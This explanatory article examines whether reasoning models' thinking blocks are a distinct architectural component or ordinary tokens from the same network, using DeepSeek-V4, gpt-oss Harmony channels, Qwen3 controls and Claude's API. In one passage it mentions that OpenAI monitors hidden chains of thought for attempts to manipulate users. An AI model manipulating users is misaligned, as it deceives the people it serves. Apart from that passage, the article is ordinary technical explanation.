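# Thinking blocks in language models: trained text pattern or architectural feature?

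## What is a thinking block, and what would make it an architectural feature?

A thinking block is a stretch of text in which a language model works on a request before it answers. Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text piece by piece. Since late 2024 many of them have written such a block first, apart from the reply meant for the user. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of documentation for developers who build on Claude, has a small example. Someone asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The thinking block names the Euclidean algorithm and works through it:

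1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
462 = 3 × 147 + 21
147 = 7 × 21 + 0

The last remainder above zero is 21. The answer text then tells the user that the greatest common divisor is 21. (The thinking that Anthropic displays is a summary of the original, which a second model prepares.)

People often call thinking a feature of a model, which could mean that it is part of the network's architecture, a behavior the network learned in training, or a function of the software around it.

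### How a model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common word is usually one token, and a rare one is split into several.

Nearly all current models are transformers, a type of neural network built as a stack of layers. The network first replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer then adjusts those vectors. Within a layer, an attention step lets each position in the text draw on earlier positions, and another step transforms each position separately. After the last layer, the network uses the vector at the last position to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. One run through the stack is called a forward pass.

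A forward pass yields a probability for each possible next token. After "147 = 7 × 21 +", for example, a competent model would put most of its probability on "0". The serving software then picks a token, either by sampling at random according to the probabilities or by taking the most likely one. It appends that token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating until the model produces a token that marks the end.

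Training sets the values of a model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that determine what each layer does. A large model has billions of them. The architecture is the structure they fit into, which consists of the layers, their connections and the computation that each token goes through. Two models with the same architecture can behave very differently if their weights differ, much as a spreadsheet gives different results when someone types in different numbers.

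Training usually runs in stages. The first produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text and may well continue a question with more questions. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own replies, a scoring rule rewards some of them, and training makes similar replies more likely. All these stages work by changing the model's weights.

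A text model takes in one sequence of tokens, with no separate inputs for instructions, messages and settings. A chat template is the rule that combines these into one string, with markers to show where each part starts. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, documents the rule for its V4 models using the question "What is 2+2?" as an example. A script joins a marker for the start of the text, the instruction "You are a helpful assistant.", a user marker, the question, an assistant marker, and finally a marker that opens a thinking block. The model continues the string with "Simple arithmetic.", a marker that closes the block, "2 + 2 = 4." and an end marker. A second script, called a parser, splits the result at the closing marker and stores the first part as reasoning and the second as the answer.

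### From scratchpads to reasoning models

Researchers got language models to write out their working several years before companies sold the ability. In 2021 a large model such as OpenAI's GPT-3 had trouble adding numbers of more than three digits. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) attributes this partly to asking the transformer for the result in one forward pass. The number of layers is fixed, so the network could not spend more computation on a harder problem before it answered. Earlier researchers had addressed that limit with new architectures that choose how long to compute. Nye and colleagues kept the existing architecture and changed its training text.

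The training text for 29 + 57 opened a "scratchpad" with a tag and recorded the steps of school addition: 9 + 7 gives 6, carry 1; 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, carry 0. It then closed the scratchpad and gave 86. After fine-tuning on 100,000 sums of up to eight digits, models trained with a scratchpad could do the task above a certain size, while those trained without one failed at every size tested. On longer sums of nine and ten digits, the models without a scratchpad failed completely, and those with one improved steadily with size. A scratchpad also raised a fine-tuned model's accuracy at evaluating polynomials from 31.8% to 50.7%. The method did not always help. With only 374 programming tasks to learn from, a model trained to trace Python code line by line predicted 5% of the outputs correctly, compared with 10% for a model trained to state the output directly.

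*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) replaced the extra training with eight worked examples in the prompt, the text that the model reads before it writes. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the answer works through 2 × 3 = 6 and 5 + 6 = 11. The model then answered new questions in the same step-by-step way. The largest GPT and PaLM models more than doubled their scores on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, but only models with around 100 billion parameters or more improved. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than when they answered immediately. On single-step problems, the gains were tiny or negative.

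The examples were not needed either. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) simply added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question. This raised the accuracy of one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, another set of arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Commonsense questions showed no such gain. The researchers' script separated the reasoning from the answer by calling the model twice, first to obtain the reasoning and then with that reasoning pasted back in, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is".

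Some writers still distinguish scratchpads from chains of thought. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a scratchpad as a workspace that stores results for later steps to reuse, whereas a chain of thought lists results one after another without managing them. The distinction concerns how the text is laid out, and both methods used ordinary transformers.

Commercial products followed in 2024. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, a DeepLearning.AI news article, mentions that Anthropic was already using a tag to produce thinking that users did not see. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, and its *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced a larger change in training, which was to use reinforcement learning to shape the chain of thought itself. On the 2024 AIME, a demanding American school mathematics exam, o1 averaged 74% with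 one attempt per problem, against 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. Accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking on each problem.

OpenAI hid the raw chain of thought from users and showed them a model-written summary. It cited user experience, competitive advantage, and a wish to monitor the chain for problems such as attempts to manipulate the user. OpenAI argued that this monitoring requires a chain that has not been trained to follow company policy or please users, and it did not want to show such text to users directly. OpenAI has since retired o1-preview, but hidden reasoning with a visible summary is still in use.

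In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose weights anyone could download. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how a first version, R1-Zero, was trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without supervised fine-tuning first. The prompt included plain English instructions to reason first and then answer, each inside its own pair of tags. Outsiders could run R1 and read everything it wrote, whereas for OpenAI's comparable model they had to rely on the company's description of the hidden text.

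### Why people expect a separate mechanism

Most people encounter thinking through a product or an API, where it looks separate from the rest of the reply. Claude's API returns a reply as a list of blocks, with one type for thinking and another for text. Chat applications tend to collapse the thinking under a heading or show it in a different style. Ronacher (2026), in *What Is Reasoning*, complains that the industry has made these traces sound "special and exotic".

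OpenAI counts and bills reasoning tokens as output tokens, but listing them separately adds to the impression that they are something different. Its developer guide, *Reasoning models*, introduces "reasoning tokens in addition to input and output tokens", which reads as though they were a third kind of token. The sample record in the same guide, however, includes 1,024 reasoning tokens in its total of 1,186 output tokens. An explanation on OpenAI's community forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, gives the example of 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer, for which OpenAI bills about 3,300 tokens at the output rate. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, written when o1 appeared, Willison described these invisible but billable tokens as "where the new magic happens".

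Hiding the reasoning can also make it seem technically unusual. Anthropic offers no setting that returns Claude's raw reasoning. Developers receive a summary or, by default on many models, an empty field with an encrypted copy that they can send back but not read. OpenAI also offers only summaries, according to its guide. People who can't compare the thinking with the answer are unlikely to discover how alike they are. OpenAI's stated reasons for hiding o1's chains of thought concerned users, competitors and monitoring, and would apply to ordinary text too.

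Finally, developers can often control thinking through settings. OpenAI's guide lists effort settings that range from "none" to "xhigh", depending on the model. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a guide to running that model on the vLLM serving software, lists Non-think, Think High and Think Max modes. Anthropic lets developers turn thinking off on Claude Sonnet 5, but the same request to Claude Opus 5.5 returns an error. A control that works on one model and fails on another makes thinking look like a component that engineers can connect in different ways.

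A company could offer the same display, billing and switch whether the model used a dedicated reasoning circuit or produced a single string of tokens, and users would notice no difference. People expect a separate mechanism because of the interface, but the interface is poor evidence that one exists.

### Three claims in one word

The claim that a model "has a thinking feature" may be about its weights. It would then mean that training has taught the model to write out its working before it answers, and that the same network with different weights would do this less or not at all. In the scratchpad experiments, for example, Nye and colleagues trained the same kind of transformer on the same sums with and without the intermediate steps, changing only the text it learned to imitate.

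The claim may instead be that the network's design includes layers, connections or operations specifically for thinking. Engineers would normally call only this an architectural feature. The networks with adjustable computation time that preceded scratchpads had such operations. So would a model that keeps its intermediate results in internal vectors instead of writing them out, which researchers call latent reasoning.

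Or the speaker may mean the serving software, which places markers in the prompt, splits up the output, hides part of it and counts the tokens. DeepSeek supplies scripts like these with the V4 model, in a separate folder. Without a parser, the thinking and the answer would reach the user as one run of text. But a programmer can rewrite the scripts without changing the network.

More than one of these claims can be true of the same product. It might combine a trained habit with software that displays it, or a special network with both. A company's announcement that its model "now thinks" could describe any of these combinations. Four tests help to tell the claims apart.

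1. Does thinking use different parameters? A yes would require parameters reserved for thinking, such as an extra group of layers that stays idle while the model writes its answer. It is not enough that the active parameters vary. In so-called mixture-of-experts models each token passes through only some of the parameters, and the selection changes from token to token in any text. Nor is it enough that training has changed the weights, if the model then uses the changed weights for the answer as well.

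2. Does the network do a different computation for each token? It might send thinking tokens through additional layers, or run the same layers several times before it produces a token. Length alone does not count. Attention looks back over everything written so far, so each new token costs a little more than the one before it, in a thinking block or in a novel. The test asks whether the procedure changes.

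3. Is the output something other than tokens? If the network passed vectors from one step to the next and wrote nothing down, its thinking would be different in kind from its answer. A marker is a weaker case. It is itself a token, and although a new one adds a row to the table of vectors with which the network represents its vocabulary, the layers and their connections stay as they were.

4. Can someone add or remove the behaviour without changing the network's design? If a prompt, a round of training or an edit to the chat template is enough, then the behaviour does not depend on a special architecture. A yes still leaves open whether training or software is responsible. When a user switches thinking off and the block disappears, the model may have stopped writing it, or the software may only have stopped showing it, and to find out which, one has to look at the tokens that the network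 actually produced.

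## Does the same next-token process write the thinking and the answer?

For models with published weights, the answer is yes. Anyone can run such a model and look at its raw output, and DeepSeek and OpenAI have also published the rules by which software prepares the input for their open models and takes the output apart. One network writes the thinking and then the answer, a token at a time, and a short program separates the two. For closed models such as Claude the answer is probably the same, but there the evidence is what the companies say about their own products. (Diffusion models, which revise many tokens at once, are a separate case even when they have a thinking mode.)

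### One reply from DeepSeek-V4

The table below follows DeepSeek's "What is 2+2?" example step by step. The prompt string ends with the marker that opens a thinking block.

| The text so far ends with | What the network does | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| (no text yet) | Nothing | Joins the instruction, the question and the markers into one string and converts it to tokens |
| the opening marker | Computes a probability for every possible next token | Picks "Simple" and appends it |
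| "Simple arithmetic." | The same | Picks the closing marker and appends it |
| the closing marker | The same | Picks "2" and appends it |
| "2 + 2 = 4." | The same | Picks the end marker and stops |
| the end marker | Nothing | Cuts the text at the closing marker and stores two fields |

Each forward pass in V4-Pro, the larger of the two V4 models, takes a token through 61 layers, according to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The output layer computes a score for each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The closing marker is one of those tokens. After "Simple arithmetic." it gets a probability, as do a line break, the word "The" and every other token, and the software picks it by the same rule as any other token.

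The probability of a whole reply is a product of such steps:

P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the reply, including the markers. If "Simple arithmetic." is three tokens long, the first three factors are for the thinking, the fourth is for the closing marker, and the rest are for the answer. The same network with the same weights computes every factor. The thinking influences the answer because it appears to the right of the bar in the later factors, meaning the network takes it as input when it predicts each token of the answer. The user's question influences the answer in the same way.

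The parser is much simpler. DeepSeek's version takes the finished output and a setting for thinking mode, which it needs because the opening marker belongs to the prompt, so the model's own output begins in the middle of a block. The parser doesn't try to repair malformed output, which DeepSeek warns the model may occasionally produce. The script that does both the encoding and the parsing takes up 29 kilobytes of an 893-gigabyte release. Developers can do without it because the vLLM serving software has its own built-in version of the encoding, as the vLLM guide to DeepSeek V4 Pro explains.

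A programmer wrote the example completion in DeepSeek's documentation, so its wording is no evidence of how V4 reasons. The format is better evidence, because *DeepSeek-V4* describes the same markers as part of the models' training.

Software also determines what happens to the thinking after the reply. In an ordinary chat, DeepSeek's script deletes the thinking from earlier replies when the user writes again. "Simple arithmetic." would then be gone from the text the network reads for the next question, and the network keeps no other record of it. In a conversation with tools, such as web search, the script keeps all the earlier thinking. The previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, lost its thinking at every new user message even when it was using tools. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the model then had to work out again where it stood in the task.

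### The same sum in OpenAI's Harmony format

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use a different layout, called Harmony. A reply consists of one or more messages, each with a header that names a channel. The model writes its chain of thought in the "analysis" channel and its answer in the "final" channel. A third channel, "commentary", mostly holds requests to outside tools.

OpenAI's guide to the format uses nearly the same question, "What is 2 + 2?". The prompt ends with a marker that starts a message and the word "assistant". Unlike DeepSeek's prompt, it doesn't open a thinking block, so the model has to write the channel name itself. The guide also gives the reply as a list of 36 numbers, one for each token:

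| Part of the reply | Number of tokens |
|---|---|
| Channel marker, the word "analysis", marker for the start of the content | 3 |
| User asks: "What is 2 + 2?" Simple arithmetic. Provide answer. | 18 |
| End-of-message marker, start-of-message marker, the word "assistant", channel marker, the word "final", marker for the start of the content | 6 |
| 2 + 2 = 4. | 8 |
| Marker for the end of the reply | 1 |

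In both the analysis channel and the final channel, "2 + 2" has the token numbers 17, 659, 220 and 17, which stand for the first digit, the plus sign, a space and the second digit. The channels share one vocabulary, so a model that has learned to write "2" in its answers has the same token available when it thinks.

The channel names are ordinary vocabulary too. "Analysis" is token 35,644 and "final" is token 17,196, whereas OpenAI's special markers have numbers above 200,000. Whether the model thinks first or answers immediately depends on which of these two words the software samples as the second token of the reply. Training has made "analysis" likely there, but if the software samples "final", the same network continues with an answer.

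OpenAI supplies a parser that can follow the reply while the model is still writing. It takes one token at a time and reports the current role, the current channel and the content so far. When the end-of-message marker and a new header arrive, the parser changes its variable for the current channel from "analysis" to "final". The network does not change at that moment, although its input is a few tokens longer. Ronacher similarly says that the parser routes the text after the analysis header into a separate stream, but that this text is of the same kind as the answer.

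The two channels differ in content, sometimes sharply. OpenAI warns developers not to show the analysis channel to users, because it has not trained the model to the same safety standards there as in the final channel. The same weights can therefore produce text in one channel that OpenAI would not accept in the other. The channel header is part of the network's input, and training can teach the network to write differently after different headers. In the same way, a model can write politely in a business letter and rudely in a film script.

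Harmony's third channel, commentary, makes the division look even more like a convention. Before a series of tool calls, a gpt-oss model sometimes writes a short plan, called a "preamble", in this channel, although users are meant to read it. Calls to built-in tools normally go into the analysis channel, but OpenAI notes that they occasionally appear in commentary instead. A model that predicts channel names from patterns learned in training could easily produce this inconsistency, but a fixed circuit for each channel would not.

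### Do the two parts use different weights?

DeepSeek did train separate models along the way. For mathematics, coding and other fields it first made specialist models, and for different amounts of thinking it ran reinforcement learning with different length penalties. It then trained one new model to imitate them all. This final model, the "student", wrote its own replies, and at each token the training compared the student's probabilities with those of a specialist, or "teacher". Over ten teachers contributed. The published training objective is a weighted sum with one term for each teacher:

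L = w₁ D(student ‖ teacher 1) + w₂ D(student ‖ teacher 2) + …

D is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and each weight w reflects a teacher's importance. The objective has no separate term for thinking. DeepSeek released only the student, which uses one set of parameters for everything it writes.

Some developers release separate weights for the thinking and non-thinking versions of a model. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding model from the software company JetBrains that comes in an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Thinking version. Both started from the same base model and have the same architecture, but JetBrains trained them separately. The Thinking version writes both the thinking and the answer, so one network still produces the whole reply.

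Mixture-of-experts models seem to be an exception because they use different parameters for different tokens. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion, about 3%, for any one token. Each layer contains 384 small sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through six of them, plus one further expert that processes every token. Some experts might therefore be used for thinking and others for answers.

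In the first three layers of V4, a fixed formula assigns experts based only on the token's number in the vocabulary, so a period goes to the same experts whether it appears in the thinking, the answer, or the user's question.

In the other layers, a component called the router scores the experts for each token, based on the token's current vector. That vector depends on the preceding text, including the markers, so the router could have learned to score certain experts higher inside a thinking block, just as it could have for Python or Chinese. Any such difference would come from training, since the design makes all 384 experts available for every token and reserves none for thinking.

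The choice of experts can vary even for the same token in the same text. Kojic and colleagues found that the software that generated replies and the software that trained the model could send a token to different experts, although both used identical weights. They attribute most of the mismatch between the two sets of probabilities to routing and some of the rest to rounding errors. During training, they ignored any token whose two probabilities were too far apart. These switches happened within text the model had already written, so a change of experts is by itself weak evidence that the model has stopped thinking and begun to answer.

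### Does the network compute differently while it thinks?

DeepSeek designed parts of V4's architecture with long reasoning in mind. In an ordinary transformer, the total computation for attention grows with the square of the text's length, so very long thinking requires a lot of it. V4 compresses the stored information about earlier tokens, by a factor of 4 in some layers and 128 in others, and keeps the most recent 128 tokens uncompressed. At a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token that V3.2 needed, and 10% of the memory for earlier tokens.

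One could fairly say that DeepSeek redesigned its network to reduce the computation that thinking requires, though it also gives the analysis of large document collections as a reason. The compression applies to every token according to its position, so it treats a million tokens of court documents the same as a million tokens of reasoning. The second test is whether the procedure changes between thinking and answer, and here it does not.

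Serving software sometimes uses a shortcut to generate text faster. Mellum 2, for example, has an extra layer that predicts one token further ahead. The main network can check the prediction, which saves time when the prediction is right. The shortcut applies to the thinking and the answer alike.

### Is anything other than text passed along?

The third test is harder because the software stores more than text. As it generates a reply, it keeps intermediate vectors for all the earlier tokens in the KV cache, so the network doesn't have to recompute them at each step. Someone might argue that the real thinking happens in these vectors and that the words are only a by-product.

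Every prediction depends on the vectors, but the network can compute them again from the text. DeepSeek relies on this during reinforcement learning, when the model writes very long replies on machines that sometimes fail. Its system logs each new token. After a serious hardware fault, the system runs the network over the logged tokens to rebuild the cache, then continues the reply where it broke off. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the log works for any unfinished reply, which would include one that broke off partway through a thinking block.

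If the model carried private state from one token to the next, the log would be missing part of the work and would not be enough to continue from. In V4 the tokens are enough. This shows that tokens are what the model passes from one step to the next, in both the thinking and the answer, but not that the words accurately describe how the network reached its answer.

Chat services usually need some small jobs done around a reply, such as titling the conversation or deciding whether to search the web. Companies often use a second, smaller model for these jobs, but DeepSeek trained V4 to do them itself when other special tokens appear in the text. The network writes a title after one such token and search queries after another. Few people would conclude that V4 has a title-writing component in its architecture. The marker that opens a thinking block works on the same principle, although the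 text after it is much longer and took far more training to produce.

### When the model never closes the block

The model has to predict the closing marker, so it can fail to produce one. Kojic and colleagues saw this when they compared Mellum 2 with two small models from Alibaba's Qwen family, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B. On a "non-trivial fraction" of prompts, these models never produced the closing marker and went on reasoning indefinitely. The report gives no exact rate. Without a limit, the runs used a lot of compute and the benchmark scores came out near zero, because a reply with no closing marker contains no answer to score.

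Suppose the model gives the marker that closes a thinking block the same probability p at every step, and the software samples at random. The chance that the block is still open after n tokens is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a thousand, the block will almost certainly close within 32,000 tokens, but if p is one in a hundred thousand, there is a 73% chance that it will still be open. In a real reply, p varies with the text, and a well-trained model makes it high once the work is finished.

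How the software picks tokens also matters. For most of their benchmarks, Kojic and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. The closing marker then appears only if it is more likely than every other token. A text that has started to repeat itself can continue forever, because the same continuation may be the most likely each time. Random sampling would give it a chance to break the loop. The failures might therefore be rarer in everyday use than in this evaluation, though they didn't test this.

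Kojic and colleagues suspect a different cause, that the smallest Qwen models had too little reinforcement learning on their own replies. They present this as a guess and did not test it. Larger models from the same families stopped much more reliably.

For the evaluation, they used a vLLM feature that forces a model out of its thinking after a set number of tokens. They set the limit at 32,000 for every thinking model, a figure they describe as generous but arbitrary. Software outside the model can therefore end a thinking block when the model doesn't. No one would need to add such a limit if thinking ended at a built-in stage of the computation, as a forward pass ends at the network's last layer.

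An unclosed block also causes a problem for the parser, which looks for a closing marker that isn't there. What the parser returns depends on how its programmer handled that case, so a user may see an empty answer or an endless display of thinking. The model's failure to write a single token could therefore look like a fault in a reasoning component.

### What companies say about closed models

Outsiders cannot run Claude or OpenAI's hosted models and read the raw tokens, so they must rely on documentation and the behavior of the APIs.

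Anthropic introduced a setting called extended thinking with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) says the setting "isn’t an option that switches to a different model". An outside commentary from the same week, Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling* (2025), took Claude 3.7 Sonnet to be Anthropic's first model explicitly trained to improve its results by writing more tokens, and mentioned reinforcement learning as part of that training. Both descriptions fit the pattern of the open models.

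Claude 3.7 Sonnet also returned its full thinking to developers, whereas the Claude 4 models returned a summary, according to *extended thinking*, an older page of Anthropic's documentation. For a time, outsiders could therefore read what the model wrote in its thinking blocks, though they couldn't inspect the network that produced it.

Anthropic's current documentation describes the thinking block as "still generated content, like the text block that follows it". Claude never receives the summary that developers get. An encrypted copy of its full reasoning is in a field called the signature. The developer sends the block back unchanged with the next request, and the server decrypts the copy and puts the original thinking back into the prompt. The server ignores any text a developer adds to an empty thinking field.

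This round trip serves the same purpose as DeepSeek's script when it keeps earlier thinking in a conversation with tools. Claude needs to read its previous working to continue it. Anthropic encrypts the working because it wants to keep it from view, whereas DeepSeek can leave it as readable text. For models that retain old thinking, Anthropic advises developers to plan their use of space "as if thinking were ordinary conversation history, because it is".

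Some Claude models can read thinking blocks that other Claude models wrote, which also suggests that the encrypted field holds mainly text. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, can read those of Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 on some platforms. Text moves easily between models, but internal vectors generally don't, because their numbers have meaning only with the weights that produced them. If the field held mainly vectors, Anthropic would need some way to translate them for each pair of models. Plain text is the simpler explanation, although Anthropic describes the field as an encrypted copy of the full reasoning without specifying the form in which the reasoning is stored.

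The label "thinking" in Claude's API also covers more than reasoning. Between tool calls, several recent models write brief progress updates, such as a note that they have found a bug and are about to edit a file. Anthropic describes these as notes for the person watching, but the API returns each one as a thinking block with its own signature. OpenAI's gpt-oss models put very similar notes in the commentary channel. The two companies label the same kind of text differently, which would be odd if the labels corresponded to parts of a network.

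OpenAI also shows users of its hosted models a summary of the reasoning. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises developers to copy the method used in ChatGPT and the OpenAI API, where a "summarizer model" reviews the reasoning and blocks harmful content. OpenAI also designed Harmony, the text format for its open models, to mimic the interface of its hosted models. This similarity suggests, though only weakly, that the hosted and open models work on a similar principle.

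Anthropic's remark about not switching models concerned Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nobody outside the company can check whether it holds for every later model. Billed token counts don't prove that all the thinking was written as tokens, because a company could have a model do part of its work in internal vectors, charge for the tokens it also wrote, and describe the result as thinking. A summary doesn't show whether the original was in clear English, a private shorthand or a mixture of languages. Closed models most likely write their thinking as tokens, with the same network that writes the answer. This conclusion rests on the companies' descriptions and the example of the open models, so it is less certain than what anyone can observe in V4 or gpt-oss.

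### Systems that sample several replies

Some products add another layer of software that runs a model many times on the same question. The simplest version samples, for instance, 64 replies and returns the most common final answer. Other versions use a model or a scoring program to compare the replies and choose the best.

OpenAI reported results of both kinds when it announced o1. The model averaged 74% on AIME with one reply per problem, 83% with a vote among 64 replies, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 replies. The model was the same in all three cases, so the improvement came from sampling more replies and selecting among them.

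DeepSeek used a more elaborate system for some of its tests on formal mathematics, which require proofs that a computer can check. V4 first wrote candidate solutions in ordinary language, and the program filtered them through a round of self-verification. In a second stage, an agent used the remaining solutions as guidance to write the formal proof, with access to a proof checker. A model still produced one token after another at each stage, but software outside the network ordered the stages, filtered the solutions and passed text from one stage to the next.

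Google has described Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini models, as a form of parallel thinking that explores several ideas at once. That could mean a program samples several replies and combines them, but the description also fits other designs. The claim that one network writes the whole reply in a single sequence holds for each sample, but not necessarily for the product as a whole. A product may generate many samples, use a second model to judge them and return only one. A user who receives a single thinking block and a single answer can't tell how many others the system discarded.

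## What do thinking switches, effort levels and token budgets act on?

Most thinking controls change the text that the network reads. Others interfere with the choice of the next token or send the request to a different set of weights. None of the controls described below alters a network's design. The possibilities follow from the probability that a model computes at every step:

P_θ(next token | prompt, reply so far)

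Software can change the prompt, write the beginning of the reply, replace the token that sampling would have picked, or load different weights (θ).

| Control | Acts on | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| /no_think in Qwen3 | Prompt | The user's message contains the flag |
| Thinking parameter in Qwen3 | Start of the reply | The chat template inserts an empty thinking block |
| Chat mode in DeepSeek-V4 | Start of the reply | The script inserts the closing marker |
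| "Reasoning: low" in gpt-oss | Prompt | The system prompt contains the line |
| Effort in DeepSeek-V4 | Prompt | The script puts a paragraph before everything else |
| Effort in DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | Prompt | The software adds a number from 1 to 100 |
| Thinking budget in Qwen3 | Choice of tokens | The software breaks off the thinking and closes the block |
| Separate Instruct and Thinking versions | Weights | The service runs a different model |

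### Switches and effort levels as text

Alibaba's Qwen3 models are hybrid models, which can reply with or without thinking. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to turn thinking off. A user can type /no_think in a message, and the model then writes an empty thinking block, an opening marker followed directly by a closing marker, before it answers. Or a developer can set a parameter that makes the chat template put the same empty block at the start of the reply. The network has to produce the block itself after /no_think and may fail to, whereas the parameter ensures that the block is already closed when the network predicts its first token.

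DeepSeek-V4's thinking switch determines which of two tokens ends the prompt. In chat mode, DeepSeek's script ends it with the marker that closes a thinking block instead of the one that opens it, so the block has an end but no beginning. The model then writes an answer because it has learned that answers follow the closing marker.

Effort levels work similarly. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), developers choose among three levels by writing a line such as "Reasoning: low" in the system prompt, the instructions that open a conversation. DeepSeek-V4 also has three levels, which DeepSeek says work "purely as a text prefix". The lowest level adds nothing. The next adds a paragraph with the phrase "Absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted" and an instruction to write out every intermediate step and rejected hypothesis. The text for the highest level opens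 with "Beyond maximum" and includes an instruction to verify the solution from several angles before stopping.

The later V4.1 Flash model replaces these paragraphs with a number. vLLM's guide to running the model, *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, explains that the software writes "Reasoning Effort: N" before the first turn, with N from 1 to 100. Level names such as "high" exist only in the software, which converts them to numbers. "High" means 75 in DeepSeek's own API but 50 in the open-source encoder that vLLM follows, so the same word produces different prompts. The number isn't a token count, and a request at effort 25 can produce thousands of tokens of thinking.

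An effort instruction can shorten the thinking by making the closing marker more likely. If the marker has a constant probability p at each token, the thinking runs for 1/p tokens on average. An instruction that raised p from 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 2,000 would therefore cut the average from 8,000 tokens to 2,000 without a token counter. The instruction can't guarantee the length of thinking in a single reply, because sampling can always produce an unusually long one.

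### Why the text controls need training

A base model has not learned to respond to /no_think with an empty thinking block. The Qwen team trained Qwen3 to do this in a stage called thinking mode fusion. They took a model already trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems and fine-tuned it on a mixture of replies with and without thinking.

To preserve the model's existing skills, the team created the thinking examples by having it answer its earlier training questions again and filtering the replies. The non-thinking examples covered coding, mathematics, translation, creative writing and role-play, and each paired the /no_think flag with an empty thinking block. Some thinking examples had no flag, which made thinking the default. In longer conversations, the team inserted several flags at random and made each reply follow the most recent one. A later round of reinforcement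 learning rewarded the model for responding correctly to the flags, among many other things.

Yang and colleagues tested the switch on Qwen3-32B with conversations that contained randomly placed flags. The model scored 88.7 after fusion and 98.9 after the final reinforcement learning. Both versions have the same architecture and read the same flags, so the improvement came from the weights. The team reported no score for the model before fusion, so the test doesn't show how well the switch works without training. But the switch failed about once in nine attempts after fusion and improved with more training, as a learned response to text would.

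Qwen3-32B's score with thinking on the 2024 AIME fell from 83.8 before fusion to 81.9 after it and 81.4 at the end of training. Its score on a coding benchmark fell from 68.4 to 65.7. The Qwen team suspected that training on a broader range of tasks had weakened the model on hard problems, and accepted the loss in exchange for versatility.

OpenAI likewise trained gpt-oss to support its three effort levels, though it describes this training in only a few sentences. A higher level lengthens the average chain of thought. DeepSeek used length penalties to train V4 to support its own effort levels.

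How much training a control needs probably depends on its wording. DeepSeek's paragraphs are plain English, and Kojima and colleagues had already obtained step-by-step answers from an ordinary model by adding one English sentence. A request to be thorough might therefore lengthen the thinking even in a model that wasn't trained on that exact paragraph. "Reasoning Effort: 25" is much less informative to a model that hasn't been trained on it, because ordinary text doesn't establish how much thinking 25 stands for. A marker newly added to the vocabulary has no meaning until the model is trained on it.

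### Cutting a thought short

A token budget can take effect while the model is writing. Qwen3's software counts the thinking tokens and stops the model when they reach the user's limit. It then inserts a sentence that begins "Considering the limited time by the user" and states that the solution must follow directly from the thinking so far. The software adds the closing marker, and the model continues with an answer. The network processes the inserted sentence the same way as the preceding thinking, and its input doesn't mark which text the software wrote.

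According to Yang and colleagues, nobody explicitly trained Qwen3 to answer from an unfinished thought. They attribute the ability to fusion, which taught the model to answer after both a complete block and an empty one. A broken-off block lies between the two. This explanation is plausible, but they did not run the same procedure on a model without fusion, so the ability may have other causes. The inserted sentence may also help the model answer, since it gives a reason for stopping that fits the text.

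On V4.1 Flash and Claude, the max_tokens setting limits the whole output, including both thinking and answer, and generation stops when the model reaches that limit. If the thinking uses all the tokens, no answer follows. vLLM warns that this happens easily with V4.1 Flash, which thinks at effort 50 by default. A request with a small limit then returns an empty answer, which "reads as a broken model and is not". The software can prevent this only by closing the thinking block while some tokens are left.

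### Switching to different weights

Some products turn thinking on by running a different model. Before Qwen3, users of Alibaba's models had to switch from Qwen2.5, which answered directly, to QwQ, which reasoned first. Qwen3 combined both modes in one model, partly so that developers would not have to deploy two. In July 2025, however, Alibaba went back to releasing separate thinking and non-thinking versions of Qwen3. JetBrains made the same choice with Mellum 2. Separate training avoids teaching one set of weights two styles, but it requires storing and serving two models.

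The thinking version of a model can still answer with an empty thinking block. *S1Arena-MM* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 models on decisions about images, video and audio, such as whether a pedestrian will start to cross a road. The study included the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B, and the researchers ended the Thinking version's prompt with an empty thinking block.

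| Accuracy without thinking | Instruct version | Thinking version |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Video | 58.2% | 59.6% |
| Audio | 62.5% | 59.8% |

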